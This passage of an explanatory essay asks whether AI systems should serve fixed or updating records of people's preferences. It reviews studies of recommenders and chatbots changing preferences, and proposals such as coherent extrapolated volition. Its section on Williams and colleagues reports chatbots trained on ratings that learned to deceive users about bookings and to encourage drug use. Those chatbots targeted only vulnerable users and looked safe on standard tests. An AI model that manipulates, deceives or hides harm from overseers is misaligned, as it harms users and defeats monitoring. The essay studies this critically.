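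But conditional records have limits. Someone has to foresee the situations and know what the person would want in them, which the person may not know. Russell, for example, doesn't know whether he would like durian. A record that includes "heroin, if addicted" also brings back the problem of the heroin model, since the AI could gain by causing the addiction. And when people change their plans, a conditional record can contradict itself. It may include the customer's preference for spinach when she orders and for crisps when the food arrives. Both preferences are about the same meal, so the AI still has to decide which to follow.

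A *changed basic preference* is one that differs even when the person's information and situation are the same. A fixed specification can't follow such a change. If the customer stops caring about her health, the AI will keep trying to serve her spinach. She could try to avoid this by recording a wish that the AI always serve whatever she later wants. But that would make the record an updating specification, and the AI could again gain by changing what she wants.

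The swap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, though asking her might if she knows the answer. Even then, a designer partly chooses where to draw the line between a changed situation and a changed basic preference, as Stigler and Becker's account of addiction illustrates. Growing old, for example, could be described as a new situation or as a source of new preferences. In practice, a conditional record covers only the changes that someone thought to include.

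### Do deeper values last?

A defender of fixed specifications can reply that people change which groceries they buy far more often than they change their values, so an AI should record the values. *Constructive Alignment* partly supports this reply. It distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and cross-cultural research finds that people organise their values around the same few themes.

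The kidney study also partly supports the defender. Participants gave their usual answer 80–94% of the time on average, and departed from it most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. If an AI picked the wrong patient in such a case, its choice would be only slightly worse by the participant's own scoring. This argument is weaker if the participant has a preferential gap, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense. She may be torn because she can't compare one patient's children with another's long wait, in which case a small difference in scores doesn't mean that little is at stake.

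Evidence on how values change over years is mixed. *Constructive Alignment* cites cultural economics research finding that broad values persist in societies over time. This doesn't establish that any one person's values are stable, because a society's average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. The paper gives no figure for how much a person's values typically change over a decade, but it cites research on ageing which finds that adolescents care more about novelty and social approval, while older adults care more about close relationships and emotional stability.

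The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom the paper also cites, argued that people's core values form early in life and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If he is right, a fixed record of values might suit each person reasonably well for life, but would suit their grandchildren less well. Wei Dai's third formula has this problem because it serves one generation forever.

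Broad values also leave much undecided. Someone may always value both saving lives and rewarding patience, and still not know which person should get the kidney. The AI would have to fill in the details using either its own judgment or the changeable preferences that the record was meant to avoid. If the record for the smog-filled city lists only that residents value pleasant surroundings, without specifying whose taste determines what is pleasant, the AI could satisfy it by teaching them to enjoy smog.

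## Do AI systems trained on people's preferences change them?

Preferences change even without AI, so to tell whether a system changed them, researchers have to compare its users with people who used a different system or none. They also need to know what goal the system served. People who argue for a fixed specification already expect a system that responds to live reactions to change preferences. Their argument would be weakened by evidence that a system using a fixed record of preferences changes them too.

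It also matters whether a chatbot changes a belief (that a policy would work), an attitude (support for the policy) or a preference between outcomes. Beliefs and attitudes can change simply because someone has learned something.

### Simulated users and "safe shifts"

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested recommendation algorithms on simulated users. The algorithm shows a user a list of items, the user picks one, and their preferences then shift a little. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions, measured in degrees, and a user enjoys an item more when its direction is closer to that of their preference. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the algorithm to satisfy, but they also give weight to what they enjoy now.

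Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences, represented as angles, all started near 130°. They made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°. An algorithm can get more engagement from predictable users, so shifting preferences towards those angles could increase engagement. One algorithm maximised engagement on the next choice only, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. Both responded to users' reactions as they came in. The long-term algorithm moved users away from their original preferences and gathered them in one region, and the short-term one did the same to a lesser degree.

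Carroll and colleagues then penalised departures from "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that designers trust not to be harmful. They used two versions. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommendations were random, which stands in for having no algorithm at all. The penalised algorithm maximised the sum of three scores, each of which rates the items a user picked by a different set of preferences:

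| Algorithm | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the scores because of rounding.)

The long-term algorithm got the most engagement, but its users' choices scored almost zero (−0.08) when judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised that score to 6.21. The higher total is weaker evidence that the penalty works, because the penalised algorithm was maximising that total.

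A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from 7,500 past sequences of choices. An algorithm trained with this model instead of the users scored 15.52 in total with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The penalty therefore helped despite some error in the estimates, at least among simulated users.

The score for initial preferences is a fixed specification, and the score for current preferences is an updating one. The penalised algorithm was optimised for both at once, so the experiment doesn't show what an algorithm with only a fixed specification would do. Carroll and colleagues didn't want such an algorithm because it might actively keep people's preferences static. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that an algorithm would benefit from changing its users' preferences, which may not be the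 case on every real platform.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots that learn from their users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, then collected new ratings, so the training followed the users' current reactions.

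They used four settings, and it learned to do something harmful in each:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, violence or theft that tempted the user | An existing desire |
| Booking | Say that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | The user's ignorance of the error |
| Advice | Leave out the drawbacks of a harmful act, such as starting to smoke | The user's indecision |
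| Politics | Agree with the user's views, however extreme | An existing opinion |

These results show manipulation more than changes in preference. The therapy and politics chatbots approved of what users already wanted or thought, and the booking chatbot gave users a false belief. Users changed their behavior only in the advice setting, where they chose the harmful act much more often. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful act had a good experience and then gave the chatbot higher ratings.

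In the therapy setting, the researchers next made most users resistant, so that only a few would reward a chatbot for encouraging their harmful behaviour. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage that behaviour, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Some descriptions labelled the user as gullible, but the result held without that label. On a service with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people, and a company that checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

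The safeguards did little, and some made the problem harder to see:

- Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this worked best everywhere. In the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York.
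- Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often found no difference between the harmful chatbots and the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared entirely.

Later work suggests that safety training can protect users in some settings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the same settings, again with simulated users, half of whom were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

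Eshuijs and colleagues found the reason by gradually making the advice setting more like the therapy one. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models seem better at responding to an explicit sign to be careful, but also at detecting and exploiting signs of approval-seeking in a user's writing. Safety training mattered more than size in the therapy setting, where two mid-sized models without it did about as much harm as the smallest chatbots.

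The training method may also explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, a method that mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say.

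Real chatbots also learn from human ratings, which is known to result in flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation of how flaws in those ratings can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone adapts to people's opinions and doesn't need to change them. Flattery might entrench an opinion, which would count as influence if the person would otherwise have dropped it, but testing only the chatbot can't show whether this happens.

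### Two real feeds

Experiments on real platforms measure actual people, but researchers have less control over the algorithm. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75%. The algorithm then learned from this behaviour and reinforced it, and the effects persisted for weeks after the campaign. The study measured what people did, so it doesn't show whether anyone came to prefer staying up late.

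In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and measured their political attitudes. A total of 4,965 people finished. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts for each user, so it was closer to serving users' live reactions than a fixed record of their preferences.

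Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but their party allegiance didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues give a likely reason. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these activists after leaving the algorithmic feed. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes. That result doesn't show that such algorithms are harmless, because they may already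 have changed people's attitudes, and the change may last.

This persistence is a problem for a fixed specification. If an AI recorded these users' political priorities after they had spent a year on the algorithmic feed, it would treat any priorities the feed had shaped as the users' own, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. But the experiment doesn't show that making people more conservative helped the algorithm meet its objective. The shift may have been a side effect of the posts it promoted.

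### Assistants that hold people to earlier norms

An AI's record of someone's values can also be out of date without being fixed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that updates its record slowly. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a person's values as V, the assistant's record of them as M, and the values that would best suit current conditions as E. At each step the record moves part of the way towards the person:

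M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Several forces act on the person at the same time. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, their values change by

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly it pulls the person back towards that record. The paper calls α "alignment strength", on the reasoning that people trust an assistant that matches their values and so let it influence them. The last parameter, w, is how strongly experience pulls the person towards values that suit the times.

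If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

(α + λ) / (λw) × v

The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), the person lags by 20v, the distance conditions move in 20 steps. The default pull doubles the lag to 40v, and a pull of 0.5 would increase it to 120v. Faster updating reduces the lag, to 24v if λ is raised to 0.5 at the default pull.

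When λ is 0, the assistant never updates its record of the person's preferences, so the record is a fixed specification. Suppose conditions change once and then stay the same. At the default settings, the record pulls on the person's preferences twice as strongly as experience does, so they move a third of the way toward the new conditions and stop. If the assistant updated its record at all, they would eventually move all the way.

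Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each with 60-dimensional values and an assistant. After a sudden change in conditions, people took longer to recover if their assistants' pull was stronger, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In an extreme case, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 were still badly adapted when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the change. They also kept using their assistants, because people in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches them, not when both are out of date.

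The delay can spread to society as a whole if institutions follow people's values. Suppose conditions move towards the average person's values at a rate of 0.05, with the other settings at their defaults. The paper's formula then implies that, if assistants exert no pull, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, and if they do, at a third.

The proposed remedy is an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its record faster whenever its user's values fall behind the times. This works in the simulation, but only if the assistant does both. If only the pull weakens, the old record drags people back once they have adapted. But the assistant has to know which values suit the times to measure how far behind its user is. A designer who decided that would have considerable power over what people come to value.

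The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that people do better the closer their values are to current conditions, so anyone who resists a bad new norm counts as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be a moral necessity. The second, more important assumption is that the assistant pulls people towards the record, which doesn't follow from the assistant's goal. An assistant could keep a fixed record of what someone wants for dinner without making him want it. The size of the effect in real life depends on how strongly assistants influence people, which researchers can measure.

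### How far can a conversation move someone?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other people used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

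The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The quiet version rarely had a chance to raise the policy, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. Even among those who received its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the quiet version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

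These figures suggest that everyday influence on any one topic is weak. But this chatbot argued against what people thought, whereas the assistants in the simulation pull people back towards values they held recently. People may resist this pull less, and it can happen without an argument.

A smaller experiment found lasting changes in moral judgment. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people who had given low ratings, the average of those ratings rose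 from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings didn't change significantly for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them twice. Teng and colleagues report that their checks rule out this drift as the explanation, but ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they provide little evidence of how extreme ratings drift.

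Chatbots can also shift people's priorities without being instructed to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. On a standard values questionnaire afterward, those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal interests, such as achievement, more weight relative to social ones than the list readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, but had almost disappeared by the next task.

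A short conversation seems to have no lasting effect on people's broad values, which mildly supports the idea of recording them. But an AI that discussed a dilemma with someone and then asked about their values would record the temporary shift the discussion caused. If the specification were fixed, it would keep that change even after the shift had faded in the person.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured people's preference for AI itself. They assigned people to describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The results cover 944 people.

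The gap makes AI look more influential than it was, because most of the change was towards human company. Based on the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the other group said before the conversation that they would prefer an AI partner. Talking to the chatbot therefore raised the share by about 2 percentage points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17.

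Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences about whom to talk to on personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only if their conversations had turned personal. This is a change in what people choose, and it favours the product they were using. They may also have learned that the product was useful. In the five-minute experiment, people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, and someone who discovers that a service is good has a reason to use it again.

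### Fixed and updating goals side by side

None of these human trials compared a system that serves people's original preferences with one that serves their latest ones. The chatbots followed researchers' instructions, so the trials measure how a chatbot can affect people, not how it would behave after training on their preferences. The simulations study that training, but with invented users. A direct test could randomly assign people to feeds that differ only in their goal. One would choose posts by what its users said they wanted when they joined, another would choose by what they say they want now, and a third would show the newest posts.

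Such a test would be difficult to run. Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly releasing a chatbot and retraining it on real people's ratings would be very costly and might be unethical in the settings they studied. Testing a feed about cooking or sport would carry less risk, but researchers would learn less about the preferences that matter most.

The trials are also too short to show whether an AI has altered the course of people's values, which can take years to change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) followed up 521 people in Britain after two weeks and found small positive effects of a role-playing exercise, but only in an exploratory analysis that didn't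 correct for multiple comparisons.

Small effects could still add up if people talk to the same assistant every day for years. The trial of quiet persuasion offers the best evidence on this so far, because Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week. They found no clear sign that the effect was growing.

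## Could the AI follow changing preferences without steering them?

A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant with a fixed specification of her preferences would keep following her first request for as long as it runs. If the specification updates, the assistant would follow her current preferences instead, which gives it a reason to soothe her worries about her health, because she would then be easier to please.

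*Constructive Alignment* observes that much safety research treats a person's preferences as a single objective whose authority never changes. But in a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants kept changing how they decided who should get a kidney. The researchers argue that choosing between someone's earlier and later preferences isn't trivial, and that the right choice depends on why the preferences changed.

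The example of the woman comes from the 2024 paper in which Carroll and colleagues introduced Derek and Bob. They compare the objective that uses a person's starting preferences with seven other rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The table lists each rule and the effect they calculate it would have on the two men.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with an ambition he doesn't pursue |
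|---|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | Each step by the preferences he has at that step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Every step by the preferences he ends up with | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Natural development | Each step by the preferences he would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
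| No influence | Moment by moment, but the AI may use only plans that let his preferences develop naturally | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| One step ahead | Only the next step, by his current preferences | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Every step by one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Better by every standard | Rejects any plan that any of his possible preference states scores below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

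Only two of these rules leave both men alone without further choices by the designers, and they do so by leaving almost everyone alone.

### Judging each moment as it comes

The moment-by-moment objective maximises

the sum over all steps t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

This is an updating specification, because θₜ is the person's preference state at step t. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks over the long term come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

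Bob's case shows what goes wrong. With the same scores as before (10 for inaction and −100 for the conspiracy material in his natural state, but 100 for the material once he believes it), the totals for two simple plans are:

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show him the material throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI loses 100 points the first time it pushes Bob and gains 100 each time after that, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step onwards. The total keeps rising because Bob's objection counts only once and the enthusiasm the AI gave him counts at every later step.

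Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite settings without chance, in which a person has two possible preference states and can't return to the first after the AI has moved him to the second. The AI's best long-run average score per step if it never changes him is judged by his original preferences, and its long-run average after changing him is judged by his new ones. If the average after the change is higher, then over a long enough period every best plan under the moment-by-moment objective changes him.

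The reason is that the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. His averages are 10 and 100. Compared with doing nothing, changing him loses 110 points on the first step and gains 90 on each later step, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. The theorem doesn't establish how long is long enough in general. It also doesn't imply that the change is bad, since it would apply equally to a tutor that gave a pupil a lasting love of mathematics.

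A defender of this objective could say that if turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is that bad, natural Bob should give it a lower score. Over 100 steps, he would have to score the first push below −8,900 to prevent it. But if natural Bob is allowed to adjust his scores to get his way, Bob the conspiracy theorist can raise his own in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever.

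Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues give figures for a case in which this assumption leads the AI to do something that a person rejects in every state. Their figures would fit a woman who is sometimes calm and sometimes excited, and whose phone can keep her excited by sending notifications:

| Her state | No notification | Notification |
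|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 0 |
| Excited | 25 | 20 |

In both states she would rather not get a notification. But she scores everything 20 points higher when she is excited, so the highest-scoring plan over ten steps is to send nine notifications, for a total of 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Sending none would total 50.

### Judging with hindsight

The final objective scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This is appealing because people often understand their own lives better when they look back.

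The problem is that the AI can choose which version of a person looks back. With Bob, a single step is enough. If the AI shows him the material, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who looks back on that step and gives it 100. If the AI does nothing, natural Bob gives the step 10. Under the moment-by-moment objective, natural Bob's opposition at least delayed the point at which influencing him produced a higher total score than leaving him alone, but here it has no effect.

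In Derek's case, the AI's best plan is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him. His ambition returns, and he then approves of the months he hated at the time. In the invented scores used earlier, he originally gives each month as a poet 10 points, so an AI that followed this plan for a year would earn 11 × 10 = 110 points, even though he would have disliked ten of those eleven months.

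Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then do well if it flatters the people judging it, sounds authoritative or leaves things out to persuade them that its answer was good.

### Would planning less far ahead help?

If influence pays only over a long enough period, designers could make the AI plan over a shorter one. An AI that planned no more than two steps ahead would have no reason to push natural Bob. The one-step-ahead objective takes this idea to its limit by making the AI consider only the next reward:

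R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Planning over a shorter period does rule out some influence. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, an AI that plans only five ahead can't learn that the change would be worthwhile. Even when the AI could bring about a change in time, there may not be enough time left for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

But some influence raises the AI's reward immediately and lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. A misleading headline gets a reader's attention now, but leaves her disillusioned with everything the site recommends. To use invented figures, suppose she normally scores a news story at 6 and clickbait at 8, but after clickbait she scores the next item at 1, whatever it is. An AI that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait, because 8 is more than 6. An AI that looks two steps ahead compares 8 + 1 = 9 with 6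 + 8 = 14 and starts with the news. It still shows clickbait second, because there is no later score to lower.

YouTube had this problem in mind when it experimented with longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to make clickbait unprofitable may also be long enough to make addiction profitable, so changing the horizon to prevent one kind of influence can encourage another.

Even for a single kind of influence, there may be no simple cut-off for how far ahead an AI must look before influencing the person becomes its best plan. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best plan if the AI looks between 6 and 15 steps ahead. At any other horizon, inaction is better. In a more contrived case, influence is the better plan at every odd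 horizon and no even one.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, which looks like planning a single step. But it chose the video it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session, and the company regularly retrained it on the resulting sessions. Each round of retraining improved the predictions, which improved the next round's choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends up behaving the same way as an algorithm that plans for the whole session. Real platforms are messier, because they also filter and reorder what they show and because users change for other reasons.

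Finally, looking only one step ahead doesn't help people whose preferences have already changed. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, the AI keeps him as he is, just as it would under a fixed specification.

### What people would have wanted anyway

The natural-development objective takes a different approach. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. If those are uncertain, it weights the possibilities by their probability:

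the sum over all steps t and all preference states θ of P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The AI cannot alter these weights, so it gains nothing by changing people's preferences. The weights can change over time, so unlike a fixed specification, this objective allows for people growing up or changing their minds. It resembles telling the AI to maximise whatever reward an envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the AI on.

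Bob fares better under this objective than under a fixed specification, even if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step. So the AI shows him the material once, for 100 points, and then stops, because Bob in his natural state scores every further showing at −100. But this works only if the AI calculates his natural development once, from the starting date. Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that makes a new plan at each step and treats the present as a new start. Each new plan then begins with Bob as a conspiracy theorist, so the AI keeps showing him the material.

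The new rule doesn't help Derek. If the AI had done nothing, he would have kept his ambition, so his natural preferences are the same as his starting ones and the AI still makes him a poet. Natural development can also be bad for people. If someone is becoming bitter without any influence from AI, this objective makes the AI serve their increasingly bitter preferences.

The no-influence objective would protect Derek. It goes back to scoring each moment by the person's preferences at the time, but forbids any plan that changes how those preferences develop:

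P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

With influence ruled out, the AI can safely try to please people as they are at each moment. But the equation allows no influence, however small or welcome. A therapy chatbot that helped a patient think differently would violate it, and so would a piano teacher. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal plan under this objective is to do nothing.

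Both objectives depend on what would have happened without the AI. Researchers can at least approximate this for one user's feed by giving some people a different feed, but they have no comparison group for a whole society. People and advanced AI would form one system, in which each constantly affects the other. Even chess programs, which are very simple compared with an AI that advises everyone on everything, have changed how people play chess and what they think of it. Imagining a world without AI doesn't give a neutral answer either, because a society that had never built it would probably have banned it, and so would be more cautious than ours. An AI that tried hard to have no effect on anyone would still have some effect, and would have to choose among the effects it could have.

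One reply is that designers needn't separate people from the AI completely, as long as they remove its incentive to change people's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training an AI to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through those preferences. Suppose a feed shows someone an angry video. If she watches it, that counts towards the feed's score. If the video also makes her angrier, so that she watches more such videos next week, the extra viewing doesn't count. The feed may still change her preferences, but it has no incentive to do so. The paper distinguishes this from trying to avoid influence and from trying to keep preferences constant. Designers also avoid what the paper calls the "unenviable task" of listing which preferences users ought to have.

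This method is a good answer to the objection that influence is unavoidable, because it accepts that point. It is less helpful to someone in Derek's position, whose preferences an AI changes as a side effect. It also still requires a comparison, since a designer has to assume what the preferences would otherwise have been in order to leave out the reward that comes from changing them. Carroll and colleagues class the method with the natural-development objective. But a mistake in the designer's assumption probably does less harm here than under the no-influence rule, where it could forbid a useful action or permit a harmful one.

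### What people would want if they knew more

Designers could simply decide which preferences are the right ones and score every step by those. In the privileged objective, a chosen preference state θ* replaces θₜ:

the sum over all steps t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*)

Bob's case looks easy because most people would trust the judgement he had before he came to believe in conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once exercise has energised her, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired.

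Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and their preferences change in the same way. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the AI influenced him, and with Diana as she is afterwards. No formula that uses only the scores and the way preferences change can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and express it as scores. It also isn't clear that the energised Diana is right, since she may have had good reason to want to be left alone when she was tired.

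In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a famous way to choose the privileged preferences. A superintelligent AI should start from "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, even though his decision is to take box A. *Extrapolating* his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew such facts, had more time to think and had become more like the person he hopes to be.

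When the AI serves many people, "coherent" means that it should act where their extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips, but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

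Such an AI would gain nothing by making people easier to please. Its target depends on people as they are now, imagined with better information, so changing them later wouldn't change the target. A fixed specification has the same advantage, but this target also leaves room for moral progress. Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built the first superintelligence. They would have ruined the future by telling it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, but might have avoided this by asking it what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments.

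This could help Bob even if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him. If he wants the material because he believes the theories, and the theories are false, a better-informed Bob wouldn't want it. Derek's case is harder, because he already knows that he would dislike being a poet and wants to be one anyway. Yudkowsky calls a person's volition *muddled* if he would want a banana only until he had one, and Derek feels much the same about poetry. More facts wouldn't resolve his conflict. If his extrapolated self still put ambition first, the AI would make him a poet, and he would be as unhappy as he is under a fixed specification.

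Arbital also explains why an AI shouldn't simply predict what people will believe in a thousand years and act on that. The AI would affect the answer, and even if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. The second problem also applies to the natural-development objective, since what people would come to want without AI isn't always what they would want on reflection. Arbital therefore limits extrapolation to changes that come from knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding and controlling oneself better.

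Yudkowsky's original version also imagined people who "had grown up farther together", which requires the AI to predict how a society would develop. This again makes it difficult to separate people from AI. Yudkowsky admits that the AI's conclusions would be one of the main forces shaping the future it was trying to extrapolate, and that he hadn't worked out how to prevent an endless loop. The best reply seems to be Arbital's narrower list, because the AI can imagine someone considering a new argument without having to predict history. But the order in which people hear arguments can affect what they conclude. Designers would have to set the procedure in advance, or the AI could steer its own target by choosing what to present to these imaginary people.

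Another objection is that nobody could calculate the answer. Societies are chaotic, meaning that small differences can grow into large ones. If an error in a prediction doubles every year, an error of 1% exceeds 100% within seven years, and halving the original error delays this by only one year. The future would also contain inventions that nobody can predict without inventing them, and other AI systems that would take as much computing power to simulate as to run. An AI might predict the range of values people will hold, as scientists can predict the climate without predicting the weather on a given day, but it couldn't determine from that range which values to serve.

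Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He uses the word *spread* for the unpredictability of someone's extrapolated wishes, and wanted the AI to measure it. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If the uncertainty is too great, it shouldn't guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way. He also suggested that distant or uncertain extrapolations should have more power to stop something than to start it. If our descendants will probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may justify protecting today's cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. (In the same paper he began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the AI's first instructions or should be left for people's extrapolated wishes to decide.)

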